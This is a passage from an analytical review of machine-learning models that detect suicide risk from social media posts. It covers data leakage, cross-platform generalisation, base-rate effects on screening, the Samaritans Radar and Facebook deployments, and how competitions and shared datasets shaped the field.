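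Cross-validation overestimated the AUC on later visits by 0.02 and the bootstrap by 0.07. Some decline was likely anyway, because the patients and the clinics' record-keeping changed between the two periods. But the bootstrap's confidence interval (0.861 to 0.890) lay entirely above the interval for the later visits (0.768 to 0.849). The bootstrap would also have led researchers to choose the wrong model, because it made training on all the patients look better than training on half of them, when the two models did equally well.

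The inflation was far smaller than in the extreme example, and the model was still useful after correction. Coley and colleagues studied one data set and one algorithm, and did not compare random forests with linear models, so their results support the first claim by Jacobucci and colleagues but do not test the second. The problem also matters more for research with patient records than for research with social media data. García-Martínez and colleagues do not list the bootstrap correction as the validation method for any of their 18 studies.

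### How common the faults are

*Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies, mainly of depression, and gives a rough idea of how often researchers make these mistakes. About 17% of the studies had not divided their data adequately into training, validation and test sets. Only 27.7% had tuned their models properly, by searching systematically for the best settings. Poor tuning can make a new model look better than older ones if researchers tune the new model and leave the others on default settings. About three-quarters of the studies used measures suited to classes of unequal size, and some of the rest relied on accuracy.

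Readers often cannot check such things for themselves. Chancellor and De Choudhury looked for five facts that anyone would need in order to reproduce a model:

| Fact | Papers reporting it (of 75) |
|---|---|
| Number of samples | 71 |
| Number of features | 42 |
| Algorithm | 73 |
| Method of validation | 72 |
| Performance | 70 |

Only 32 papers reported all five facts, though 67 reported at least four. The number of features was most often missing, and readers need it to judge how easily a model could have memorised its training cases. Even a paper that reports all five can leave out whether the same people were in the training and test sets, or whether the researchers had removed duplicates.

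The most recent assessment is the November 2026 review by García-Martínez and colleagues. They registered the review in advance and searched the literature four times between July 2021 and September 2026. They accepted only studies whose models used psychologically meaningful information, such as emotion categories or predicted loneliness, and they excluded conference papers. These criteria produced a set of 18 studies that leaves out much of the work by computer scientists.

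The reviewers judged each study with PROBAST+AI, a standard tool for assessing prediction models. It covers four areas, and the reviewers rated a study at high risk of bias overall if it was at high risk in any one of them.

| Area | High risk | Unclear | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Predictors | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Outcome | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Analysis | 11 | 4 | 3 |
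| Overall | 13 | 5 | 0 |

Analysis, which includes testing the model, was the weakest area, partly because researchers often did not adequately separate building a model from evaluating it. Two of the 13 high-risk studies, the multi-task Reddit network and the original SAIPH study, received that rating because of how researchers chose participants, and their analysis was rated unclear rather than high-risk. A high-risk rating means a score could be wrong but does not show by how much.

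The reviewers rated the risk for outcomes as low even though many of these studies took their labels from text. They dealt with that problem partly by judging separately whether each study suited its intended use, and they had serious concerns about 14 of the 18.

The 2026 update used ChatGPT to sort new records into eligible, ineligible and uncertain, help extract data, and draft preliminary ratings of bias. People checked every record, and no study was excluded on ChatGPT's output alone. Two reviewers independently checked each rating, and others settled disagreements. But only one person read each record at the first stage of screening, whereas two had done so independently in the original review. Reviewers who start from a draft rating may also be inclined to accept it. The totals are probably sound, because the two older reviews reported the same faults, but individual ratings deserve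 some caution.

### A strict test with a high score

In *Explainable Text-Based Depression and Suicide Risk Prediction from Social Media*, Rehman, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) reported a very high AUC of 0.944 for their BERT and graph hybrid, even with a strong test design. They assigned each of their 2,128 users to only one of the training, validation and test groups, fitted the word statistics on the training data only, and chose features by cross-validation within that data. They also built a separate graph for each group so that no connection could carry information between groups.

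The 93.1% accuracy covers three classes: neutral, depressed and suicidal ideation. Always predicting "neutral" would have scored 55%. On the same task, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.741 and BERT alone reached 0.902. Five runs with different random starting points gave almost the same results.

Researchers can get an AUC above 0.9 without training the model on data from the test users, so that kind of leakage cannot explain every high score. It also cannot explain Feng and colleagues' average AUC of 0.96 for risk and protective factors.

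Rehman and colleagues did not run the same model on a version of the data with users mixed across training and test data, so the effect of mixing users on reported accuracy remains unknown. Their labels also have the weaknesses of other text-based labels, and the model's two top features were the words "suicide" and "die". All 1,700 posts labelled as suicidal came from CLPsych, one of the two collections, so the model could have performed better on the merged data by learning to tell the collections apart. That cannot fully explain its performance, because the AUC within CLPsych alone was 0.947.

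The paper's details also raise doubts. Rehman and colleagues describe their data links as copies of the original competition data, but the CLPsych link leads to a Kaggle set named for cognitive distortions, which are habits of biased thinking, not levels of suicide risk. They also report a positive predictive value for suicidal posts of 0.89 in one table and 0.74 in another, at the same sensitivity of 0.90. Another team needs to confirm the score, and the model has not been tested on a different platform.

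### Moving a model to another platform

Even when no training data leaks into the test set, splitting one dataset tests a model only on more data of the same kind. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained depression classifiers on one platform and tested them on another, and performance dropped substantially. They also found several confounding factors (differences between the groups other than depression) that may lead researchers to overestimate performance.

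*Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection* (2022) lists some of the factors that Harrigian's team examined. One is a mismatch in time. If the depressed users' posts date from 2020 and the comparison posts from 2016, a model can separate the groups by detecting mentions of the pandemic. Another is self-disclosure bias, since people who announce a diagnosis may write differently from people who have the illness and keep it private. Other factors include sample size, class balance and the delay between training a model and using it.

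Chua, Caines and Yannakoudakis (2022) designed models to learn about depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicide risk from several platforms at once, because a model built on one source may perform significantly worse on others. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* reports that MentalBERT reached an AUC of 0.962 on 19,800 posts pooled from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, but that models consistently performed worse when moved between platforms.

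The largest drops in performance are in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (Pall and Yadav, 2026). Pall and Yadav trained transformers on 35,556 posts from a Kaggle collection, each labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. They then tested the models on posts from the same collection, 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets.

| Model | AUC, same collection | AUC, Reddit | AUC, Twitter |
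|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.984 | 0.645 | 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.987 | 0.637 | 0.603 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.983 | 0.685 | 0.611 |

A fourth model did slightly better on Reddit (0.703), but it had already trained on the Reddit collection. The average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy also grew, from about 6 percentage points on their own collection to 50 or more on Twitter. The ten words that most influenced each model differed almost entirely from one platform to the next.

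These results probably overstate the loss from changing platforms, because the labels changed as well. The Reddit and Twitter posts had emotion labels, and Pall and Yadav converted sadness to "depression", fear to "anxiety" and anger to "stress". A good depression detector should often not classify a sad comment as depression, but would be scored as wrong for this in their test. The texts also differ in length, averaging 118 words in the training collection, 19 on Twitter and 14 on Reddit. None of the classes was suicidal ideation, so the figures are only indirect evidence about suicide models.

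Pall and Yadav also tested two ways of improving the models' performance on a new platform, each using a tenth of that platform's labelled posts (625 from Reddit or 286 from Twitter). Rescaling the models' confidence removed 88% of the calibration error but left the AUC almost unchanged, because it barely changes how the models rank posts. Continuing the training on the new posts raised the average AUC by 0.216. A few hundred local examples may therefore recover much of the loss, but the extra training also taught the models the new labels, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

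## What the scores mean for screening whole populations

Even a model that kept its accuracy on a new platform would raise many false alarms if used to screen every user, because most users are not suicidal. For example, SAIPH, a model that forecasts tweets about suicidal thoughts, had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78.9%. Roy and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced the two on their test data, so these figures are probably slightly high.

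### From sensitivity and specificity to correct flags

In a group of 10,000 people, 500 of whom (5%) have suicidal thoughts, a model with SAIPH's figures would flag 80% of the 500, or 400 people. It would also wrongly flag 21.1% of the other 9,500, or about 2,005 people. Of the roughly 2,405 people flagged, 400 would have suicidal thoughts, so the positive predictive value, or share of flags that are correct, would be about 17%. The table shows the same calculation for a much higher and a much lower base rate.

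| Base rate | Cases in 10,000 people | Cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,055 | 79% |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 2,005 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 40 | 2,099 | 2% |

A team that tested this model on equal numbers of cases and non-cases could report that 79% of the model's flags were correct. In a population where one person in 20 has suicidal thoughts, five in six of the model's flags would be wrong.

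Odds give the same result more quickly. The positive likelihood ratio is the share of cases flagged divided by the share of non-cases flagged, here 0.80 ÷ 0.211 = 3.8. A flag multiplies a person's odds of being a case by that number. At a base rate of 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19, and a flag raises them to 3.8 to 19, or 1 to 5. A flag is therefore informative, even though most flagged people are not suicidal.

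At that base rate, a model would need a likelihood ratio of 19 for half its flags to be correct. A strict threshold might achieve this by flagging 19% of cases and 1% of non-cases, but it would miss about four out of five suicidal people.

Roy and colleagues also estimated that if 10% of people had suicidal thoughts, there would be 2.4 false alarms for every correct flag. For suicide attempts, they expected about 53 false alarms per correct flag, which implies a base rate of around 0.5%. They concluded that relying on such tests alone would probably put an intolerable burden on health services.

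### How common the outcomes are

The US government's yearly survey of drug use and mental health provides realistic base rates. In 2025, 5.3% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide, and the rate among adolescents aged 12 to 17 was almost twice as high (SAMHSA, 2026). The table shows what share of flags would be correct if a model had SAIPH's sensitivity and specificity for every outcome.

| Outcome in the past year | Adults | Correct flags, adults | Aged 12 to 17 | Correct flags, aged 12 to 17 |
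|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 5.3% | 17.5% | 10.3% | 30.3% |
| Made a plan | 1.8% | 6.5% | 5.1% | 16.9% |
| Attempted suicide | 0.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 10.2% |

These percentages cover a whole year, and fewer people have suicidal thoughts in any particular week. If the aim is to find people who are suicidal now, the base rate is lower, and a smaller share of flags will be correct.

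Suicide deaths are far rarer. The CDC's *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury* page gives 48,824 suicides in the US in 2024, or 14.4 per 100,000 people. In a million people, that is 144 deaths a year. A model with SAIPH's sensitivity and specificity would flag 115 of those 144 people and about 211,000 others, so roughly one flag in 1,800 would be correct. Preventing deaths in the coming week would mean finding about three people in the million.

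A sensitivity of 80% is also too optimistic for predicting suicide deaths. SAIPH was trained to predict tweets about suicidal thoughts, and most of the people who died by suicide in McHugh and colleagues' review had not expressed such thoughts when assessed.

Choosing where to use a model can help more than improving it. In RSD-15K, annotators found some risk in 68% of posts from r/SuicideWatch. At that base rate, about 89% of the flags from a model with SAIPH's sensitivity and specificity would be correct. SAIPH would probably do worse there, since nearly everyone on the forum writes about distress, but the higher base rate still makes a support forum a more promising place for such a tool than a whole platform.

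Scanning individual posts adds a further difficulty, because people post repeatedly. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts and its errors are independent. Someone who writes ten harmless posts then has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, and someone who writes a hundred has about a 63% chance. In practice, the same person's posts tend to cause the same errors, so false alarms would fall more heavily on some people, such as those who use dark humour.

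### Evidence from medical records

Researchers have tested suicide prediction against deaths and hospital visits much more often with medical records than with social media. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched eight databases up to April 2025 and pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 suicides or episodes of self-harm. They counted only suicide deaths and self-harm treated in hospital as outcomes, and excluded self-reports.

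Thirty-six of the studies were cohort studies, in which researchers take a group of people and check who later had the outcome. The other 17 were case-control studies, in which researchers compare selected people who had the outcome with selected people who did not.

| Outcome and design | Estimates | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 12 | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
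| Self-harm, cohort | 20 | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 13 | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 7 | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

Spittal and colleagues calculated every predictive value with base rates from the cohort studies, because researchers choose the proportion of cases in a case-control study. They estimated that if a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best they found, were used to predict suicide in the general population, only 0.1% of its flags would be correct. The figure would be 17% for suicide among people who had been in hospital for self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in the same group.

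Even the 66% figure covers a whole year, but a hospital deciding whom to watch closely needs to know about the next few days or weeks. After discharge from psychiatric care, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% within four weeks.

They concluded that the models were too inaccurate to screen for suicide risk or to decide who gets treatment. The models met one of twelve accepted principles for screening programmes and partly met another. They recommended assessing the needs of every patient treated in hospital for self-harm, treating the risks that can change, and providing aftercare known to work.

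That conclusion is stronger for screening than for deciding who gets help. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which follow-up contact was cost-effective if the test used to select people had a sensitivity of at least 17% at 95% specificity. For cognitive behavioural therapy the minimum was 36%. The pooled models exceed both minimums. Spittal and colleagues object that more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves or die by suicide would be classed as low risk and miss out on help. This objection is serious if people with low scores lose care, but much weaker if a high score only adds to the care everyone gets.

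The pooled figures are also rough. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias and left out 48 others because they reported too little data.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021), reached a similar result for deaths alone. It pooled 102 models from 86 papers, covering 20 million people and 106,902 suicides. Few of the models used machine learning, and some were clinicians' judgements. The pooled AUC was 0.79, but the average positive predictive value was 2.8% in the 36 cohort studies that supplied one. Corke and colleagues therefore estimated that 34 of every 35 predictions of suicide were false positives.

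The 95% confidence interval for the 2.8% ran from 1.8% to 4.3%, so the true share of wrong predictions could be anywhere from about 95.7% to 98.2%. Researchers had also scored most of these models on the same people they used to fit them, so the models would probably do worse on new people. The pooled odds ratio was 11.6 for machine learning models and 7.7 for all models, but the difference between types of model was not statistically significant.

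### What carries over to social media

Both meta-analyses mainly cover patients and official records, so their accuracy figures do not transfer to social media posts, which contain different information. Posts might be better for short-term prediction, since people can write about a bad week long before a doctor records anything. Most social media studies also predict suicidal thoughts, which are much more common than suicide deaths, so a larger share of their flags can be correct.

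The effect of the base rate does carry over to social media, and it is worse for deaths. Recently hospitalized patients are at much higher risk than ordinary platform users, so a model with the same accuracy would have a larger share of wrong flags on the platform. The photo model of Badian and colleagues had a positive predictive value of 30% in a sample where 10.9% of people were at high risk. Its definition of high risk is closest to having made a suicide plan, which 1.8% of US adults did in 2025. At that base rate, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

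For the same outcome, the case-control studies had an average AUC of 0.93 and the cohort studies had 0.80. One of the case-control studies compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people, two groups that are easy to tell apart. Most social media studies also choose their cases and comparison users separately, so some of their high scores would probably fall by a similar amount in a cohort study.

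### Samaritans Radar

Two organisations have run large tools of this kind in public. On 29 October 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched Samaritans Radar, a free plug-in for Twitter. It checked tweets from the accounts each subscriber followed against a list of words and phrases, and emailed the subscriber any tweet that matched, with a link to advice on offering support. Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to notice a friend's tweet they had missed.

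Researchers at Cardiff University had used text mining and machine learning to compile a list of words linked to suicidal thoughts, which informed the tool's algorithm (Cardiff University's *Collaborative Online Social Media Observatory contributes to potentially life-saving mobile app* (2014)). Samaritans also pointed to a 2013 study linking rates of worrying tweets to actual suicide rates, probably the comparison of US states by Jashinsky and colleagues. The charity's account of the tool gives no figure for how many alerts were correct.

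Critics objected mainly to how the tool treated the people it monitored. Nobody asked for their consent or told them that a follower had signed up. They could opt out by sending Samaritans a direct message, according to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*, but only if they had heard of the tool. Bullies could use the alerts to learn when a target was vulnerable. Some users with mental health problems said they would censor their tweets, which would have deprived them of a place to find support.

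Samaritans defended the tool at first, then suspended it on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and apologised a week later. It closed the tool permanently in March 2015, before anyone had established whether it worked, and deleted the data. Civil Society reported that the chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, cited concerns about data protection and privacy.

EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, added that the tool's guesses about people were arguably new personal data in legal terms, even though the tweets were public.

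### Facebook's automated detection

In 2017, Facebook began using machine learning to find posts by people at risk of suicide, and that November it extended the system beyond the US. Users could already report worrying posts by others. The new system searched for such posts itself, and trained staff reviewed the posts it found.

Facebook's product director Catherine Card described the method a year later. According to Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, it worked in four steps:

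1. Text classifiers scored a post and the comments under it by how closely they resembled confirmed cases. Comments asking where the person was suggested more urgency than general offers of support.
2. A random forest combined these scores with other details, such as the time of day and the day of the week.
3. Staff reviewed the posts that scored high enough, just as they did posts reported by users.
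4. If they thought the person was at risk, Facebook showed that person helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. In serious cases it could call the local authorities.

Early versions of the system flagged too many jokes and exaggerations to be useful to the reviewers. The engineers had been using ordinary posts as the non-suicidal examples in training, and these are easy to tell from suicidal ones. They improved the system by using posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless. Many academic data sets leave out such difficult examples, though the labels here were still proxies.

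Facebook disclosed how often it acted on suspected suicide risk, but not how accurate its judgments were. It reported that first responders made over 100 checks on people in one month of 2017. A year later the company's head of safety put the number of reports at 3,500 in twelve months, or about ten a day, not counting cases that began with a user's report (MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018)). These figures do not show how many posts the system flagged or how many flags reviewers rejected. Facebook could have published the number of rejected flags, because its staff judged every flag.

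Facebook said that it did not track the outcomes of its calls to the police, for privacy reasons, according to The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018). Users could opt out only by not posting or by leaving Facebook. The screening system did not operate in the European Union, where data protection law restricts the collection of health information.

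The New York Times obtained police reports on four cases:

- In South Carolina, Facebook gave police the location of a man who was attempting suicide on a live video. Two other callers had not known where he was. Officers found him and he went to hospital.
- In Massachusetts, Facebook called almost an hour after another police department had raised the alarm. The man had died.
- In Georgia, Facebook called after officers had already found a teenager, who survived.
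- In Ohio, a woman who had posted about intending to end her life told an officer that she had no suicidal thoughts. He told her that she had to go to hospital, voluntarily or in custody.

Four cases cannot show how often the system helped. False alarms are also hard to count, as the Ohio case shows, because people with suicidal thoughts often deny them, especially to a police officer who arrives unannounced.

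Meta, formerly Facebook, still runs automated detection on Facebook and Instagram. Its safety page, *Suicide prevention*, describes machine learning that finds possible cases "in many countries" and ranks reports by urgency for staff, but it gives no accuracy figures. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in the previous year. That total may include cases reported by users, so it is not directly comparable with the 3,500.

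Since July 2026 Meta has also alerted parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. Staff review each flagged chat before an alert goes out. In ambiguous cases they alert the parent, and Meta accepts that some of these alerts will be unnecessary. When it announced the alerts, Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services about chatbot conversations, including those of adults.

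Unlike a screening test for suicidal thoughts, Meta's system leads to a call for help only in what the company judges to be emergencies. It can therefore avoid most of the false alarms in the calculations above, but it also refers very few of the people at risk. It has made 19,000 referrals worldwide, while 13.9 million adults in the US alone had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025.

### The costs and benefits of acting on a flag

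Supporters of these tools argue that a false alarm does little harm if the response is mild. Roy and colleagues suggest showing flagged people information about suicide prevention or directing them to anonymous online support. They reason that most people are used to ignoring irrelevant advertisements and could ignore these messages too. At a base rate of 5%, such a tool would show five people an unnecessary message for each suicidal person it reached. Displaying a helpline number costs almost nothing, so it might be worthwhile even if only a few people used it.

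Human review makes stronger responses more reasonable. In the example of 10,000 people, the model flagged 400 cases and 2,005 non-cases. If reviewers then kept 80% of the true cases and rejected 95% of the false ones, they would pass on 320 cases and about 100 non-cases. About 76% of the remaining flags would be correct, up from 17%, but overall sensitivity would fall from 80% to 64%.

These reviewer figures are invented, and real reviewers may do worse. They judge the same posts that the model scored, so a misleading post may lead to errors by both, and they cannot find people the model missed. But the example shows why a system can be useful for deciding what staff read first even when most of its flags are wrong.

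The harms increase with the force of the response. An unwanted police visit can frighten someone, and critics of Facebook's system warned that it could lead to an arrest, a shooting or a suicide. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* connects this danger to racism in American policing, and notes that it is unclear what information Facebook passes to the police. Reports from people can also lead to such visits. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes a two-hour police visit to a woman who was not suicidal at the time, after an acquaintance reported song lyrics she had posted on Facebook. Automation can multiply such reports.

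Even a gentle response requires a company to scan everyone's posts and infer something about their mental health. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention*, the health law scholar Mason Marks warns that these inferences could reach advertisers and data brokers. Other possible harms he lists are stigma, needless confinement in hospital and an increased risk of suicide. Marks argues that Facebook's programme amounted to practising medicine, so regulators should demand evidence that it was safe and effective. Facebook disputed that the programme was health screening.

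Such evidence would have to show that people fare better when someone acts on the flags. Corke and colleagues argue that a prediction model should ultimately be judged by whether it reduces deaths. Neither Samaritans nor Facebook published a trial of its tool. The closest comparison in The New York Times' report came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses medical records to identify veterans at high risk and offers them appointments and other services. Preliminary results showed fewer deaths from all causes among participants than among non-participants. Veterans who accept help may differ from those who don't, so this is only weak evidence that the programme saved lives.

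If an intervention cut suicides by a fifth, from 14.4 to 11.5 per 100,000 a year, a randomised trial would need about 2.5 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With suicide attempts as the outcome, at the survey's rate of 0.9%, about 39,000 in each group would be enough. Few university teams could recruit millions of people, but a platform the size of Facebook could. It would still need users' consent to link their accounts to death or hospital records, and it would have to decide what to do for people its system flagged in the comparison group.

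## What drove the growth in studies

Training a classifier takes much less work than running a randomised trial on a social media platform, which probably explains much of the growth in classifier papers since 2013, though the amount of growth depends on which papers one counts. A classifier needs only a set of labelled posts and a little computing, while a trial would need years of work and the help of the company that runs the platform. Qi and colleagues, for example, adapted a language model to Weibo posts in about an hour.

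### How fast the literature grew

Chancellor and De Choudhury give the clearest yearly figures. Their sample has eight papers from 2013, 19 from 2017 and 16 from 2018. The number of papers grew by about 24% a year from 2013 to 2017, or about 15% a year from 2013 to 2018. The papers cover mental health in general, and fewer than a third concern suicidality.

*Emerging Themes and Research Frontiers in Suicide Prediction* analysed 1,328 publications on suicide prediction by any method, dated from 1990 to October 2023, in Web of Science, an index of academic publications. The number published each year grew by 10.7% on average, doubling about every seven years. Only 19 were conference papers, so this count probably misses most of the work by computer scientists.

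| Source | What it counts | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chancellor and De Choudhury | 75 papers on predicting mental health from social media, 2013 to 2018 | 8 papers in 2013, 19 in 2017, 16 in 2018 |
| Bernert and colleagues | 87 journal articles on suicide and machine learning, to November 2018; 10 used social media data | Nearly half from the last three years |
| García-Martínez and colleagues | 18 journal articles on suicide risk and social media, to September 2026 | More than half from 2024 onwards |
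| *Emerging Themes and Research Frontiers in Suicide Prediction* | 1,328 publications on suicide prediction, 1990 to October 2023 | 10.7% a year |

The 18 articles suggest that growth has continued, but they don't measure its speed well, because García-Martínez and colleagues searched somewhat different databases in 2026 than in earlier years and included only models that used psychological information. None of these sources gives the yearly number of social media suicide studies up to 2026.

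### Free data and free models

Early researchers usually had to label their own data. Abdulsalam and Alhothali (2022), in *Suicidal Ideation Detection on Social Media*, reviewed 24 studies from 2014 to 2020 and found that most used posts labelled by hand. Hand labelling was slow, and Vioules and colleagues had eight researchers and a mental health professional label 5,446 tweets. Shah and colleagues avoided it by labelling posts according to where they were posted, with one label for 3,549 posts from r/SuicideWatch and the other for 3,549 posts from elsewhere on Reddit.

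The Kaggle set of 232,074 posts, which also takes its labels from the forum, made this shortcut available to everyone, so researchers could now write a paper without collecting or labelling data themselves. For instance, Aldhyani, Alsubari and colleagues built the system in *Detecting and Analyzing Suicidal Ideation on Social Media* (2022) on publicly available Reddit data. At least five of the 18 studies in the review by García-Martínez and colleagues relied wholly or partly on data that others had labelled. One of the five also tested its model on a Reddit set of exactly 232,074 posts, evidently the Kaggle set.

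Shared data sets let researchers compare models on the same posts, and fewer people have to read and label distressing material. Since platforms restricted access in 2023, an old data set may also be the only one a small team can get.

Free pretrained models reduced the work further. Li, Li and Gao ran their experiments on Google Colab Pro, a subscription computing service. In a 2024 competition, 11 teams used smaller models such as BERT and five used large language models. The organisers concluded that large models could do well with fewer improvements, according to IEEE BigData's summary. A team without a specialised method could therefore expect a respectable score.

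These developments came too late to explain the earliest growth. The yearly number of papers in Chancellor and De Choudhury's sample had already more than doubled by 2017. BERT appeared in 2018, the first competition on Reddit users' suicide risk took place in 2019, and the Kaggle set includes posts up to January 2021. Open access to Twitter and Reddit fits the early period better. The evidence also shows only what researchers used, so it doesn't establish why they chose the subject.

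### The CLPsych competitions

Competitions known as shared tasks gave researchers data, a deadline and a place to publish. The organisers give every team the same labelled posts, keep the labels for a test set secret and rank the teams by score.

The best-known series of shared tasks is run by CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. In the 2019 task, described in *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task* (Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues, 2019), fifteen teams sorted Reddit users into no, low, moderate or severe risk. They used the Maryland data, which people had labeled after reading the posts. Two versions of the task covered people who had posted in r/SuicideWatch. A third, closer to real screening, used only people's everyday posts in other forums.

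Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026) write in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* that the organisers chose four levels because a simple "at risk" flag would pick out more people than anyone could respond to. The 2024 task also required systems to highlight the text that supported each assessment, so that a reviewer could see why a post was flagged. In 2026 CLPsych asked teams to analyse posts in time order and describe the psychological processes leading up to a change in someone's mental state.

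Each change brought the task a little closer to what a clinician would want to know, but teams still worked from posts alone.

A separate yearly series, eRisk, began in 2017 and reached its tenth edition in 2026. According to *eRisk 2026* (2026), it has focused on problems such as depression, anorexia and pathological gambling, and its organisers build data sets for the participants. Researchers, including Rehman and colleagues, have reused data from both series.

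### The IEEE BigData Cups

IEEE BigData, a computer science conference, has run a competition on suicide risk every year since 2024. *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, gives the number of registered teams for the first two. The 2026 figure comes from Shelat and colleagues, who entered that year. It counts teams on the public leaderboard, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier figures.

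| Year | Task | Teams | Finalists | Invited papers or talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Sort single posts into four risk levels | 21 registered | 13 | 9 |
| 2025 | Sort users into risk levels from their past posts | 36 registered | 16 | 8 |
| 2026 | Sort single posts, quote the supporting words, identify 24 risk and protective factors | 53 on the leaderboard | not yet reported | not yet reported |

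Seventeen teams received invitations in the first two years. For comparison, Chancellor and De Choudhury found 22 papers on suicidality from the six years to 2018. García-Martínez and colleagues excluded conference papers, so their review would not count papers in the Cups' proceedings.

In 2024 the teams received 500 labelled posts, 1,500 unlabelled posts and a test set of 100 posts, so each test post accounted for about one percentage point of accuracy. *Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Semi-Supervised Learning* (2024), one of the entries, describes the four risk levels. "Indicator" meant no explicit expression about suicide, "ideation" meant suicidal expression without a plan, "behavior" meant a plan or self-harm, and "attempt" meant a past attempt.

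For 2026 the organisers proposed a more clinical task, in which teams would assess each person from their whole posting history and macro F1 would give all four risk levels equal weight. They explained that detecting high-risk cases accurately was "clinically critical". In the competition itself, teams classified single posts and the risk level was scored with weighted F1, as Feng and colleagues describe. Only 7% of the labelled posts were in the "attempt" category, so if the test posts were similar, that category would count for about 7% of the risk score, instead of 25% under macro F1.

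The risk level counted for 40% of the overall score, and the supporting words and the factors counted for 30% each. The best team on the public leaderboard scored 0.7951. Shelat and colleagues came third with 0.7781, Feng and colleagues scored 0.7738, and Li, Li and Gao came ninth with 0.7627.

### What a leaderboard rewards

The gap between third and ninth place was 0.0154, and a few posts with rare factors could produce a gap of about that size. The rarest of the 24 factors appeared in eight of the 1,635 labelled posts, so one would expect it in about two of the 378 leaderboard posts. It still made up 1/24 of the factor score, which was 30% of the total. A model that found both posts without a false alarm would therefore score 0.0125 more overall than one that found neither.

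Chance in training also affects scores. Shelat and colleagues trained the same factor model three times, changing only the random starting point, and got F1 scores of 0.518, 0.596 and 0.613. That range amounts to 0.028 on the overall scale. Teams usually average several models, which makes their final scores steadier.

Shelat and colleagues then tested 31 standard techniques, such as larger models, artificial training posts and different ways of weighting rare cases. In roughly 300 experiments, only five gave reliable gains. The team estimated that picking the best of eight equally good versions would make the winner look up to about 0.014 better than it was. One change that had seemed a clear improvement in their own tests lowered their leaderboard score by 0.026. They also tried labelling the unlabelled posts with their own model and training on the result, the technique behind the strongest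 entry in an earlier Cup, but it made no measurable difference.

In *Beyond Risk Prediction*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) sent long posts to a separate model. This changed 17 of 1,635 predictions, for a net gain of three correct answers, and raised the weighted F1 from 0.8067 to 0.8088. But on the leaderboard, the new system did no better than the old one.

Competing teams have little to gain from better labels, because the organisers score every entry against their own private labels. A model that copies the annotators' mistakes therefore scores higher than one that avoids them. Shelat and colleagues found 163 pairs of nearly identical posts in the labelled data, and in about one pair in 15 the annotators had given the two posts different risk levels. Clearer rules for annotators might fix many of these disagreements, but writing them would not improve a team's ranking.

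Teams described the labels differently. Feng and colleagues took the lowest level to mean that a post did not explicitly mention suicide, while Shelat and colleagues took it to mean that a post concerned suicide but showed no risk to the writer. A post by someone in danger who writes only about feeling worthless would fit the first description but not the second. The difference would matter a great deal to a moderator, but a team could ignore it as long as its model matched the organisers' labels.

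Competitions are still better than letting every team design its own test, because the secret answers make it harder to tune a model to the test set and every team is tested on the same posts. As a further precaution, Li, Li and Gao chose their settings on one part of the data and checked them on two other parts. Competitions solve part of the testing problem but don't improve the labels.

### Accuracies up to 99.99%

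Because there is no common test, researchers often compare scores from different data sets. In their October 2026 study of Amharic posts, Woldegiorgis and colleagues compare their own accuracy of about 83% with results from 13 earlier papers on suicidal ideation or depression. The highest accuracy among those papers is 99.99%, from a system that turned posts and emojis into pictures and classified the pictures with image networks. Other papers reported 99.6%, 98.2% and 97.7%. Nine of the 13 name Reddit as a source.

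An accuracy of 99.99% means the model disagrees with the labels on one post in 10,000. Annotators in the Amharic study agreed on only 96.7% of posts, even though they just had to choose between suicidal and non-suicidal. A score far above human agreement suggests that the classes differ in something simpler than suicidal meaning, such as the forum the posts came from, or that the training data included copies of test posts.

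In another paper on the list, F1 scores varied widely with the data, at 0.97, 0.75 and 0.68 on three different datasets. A team that reported only the first score would appear far ahead of a team that reported only the last.

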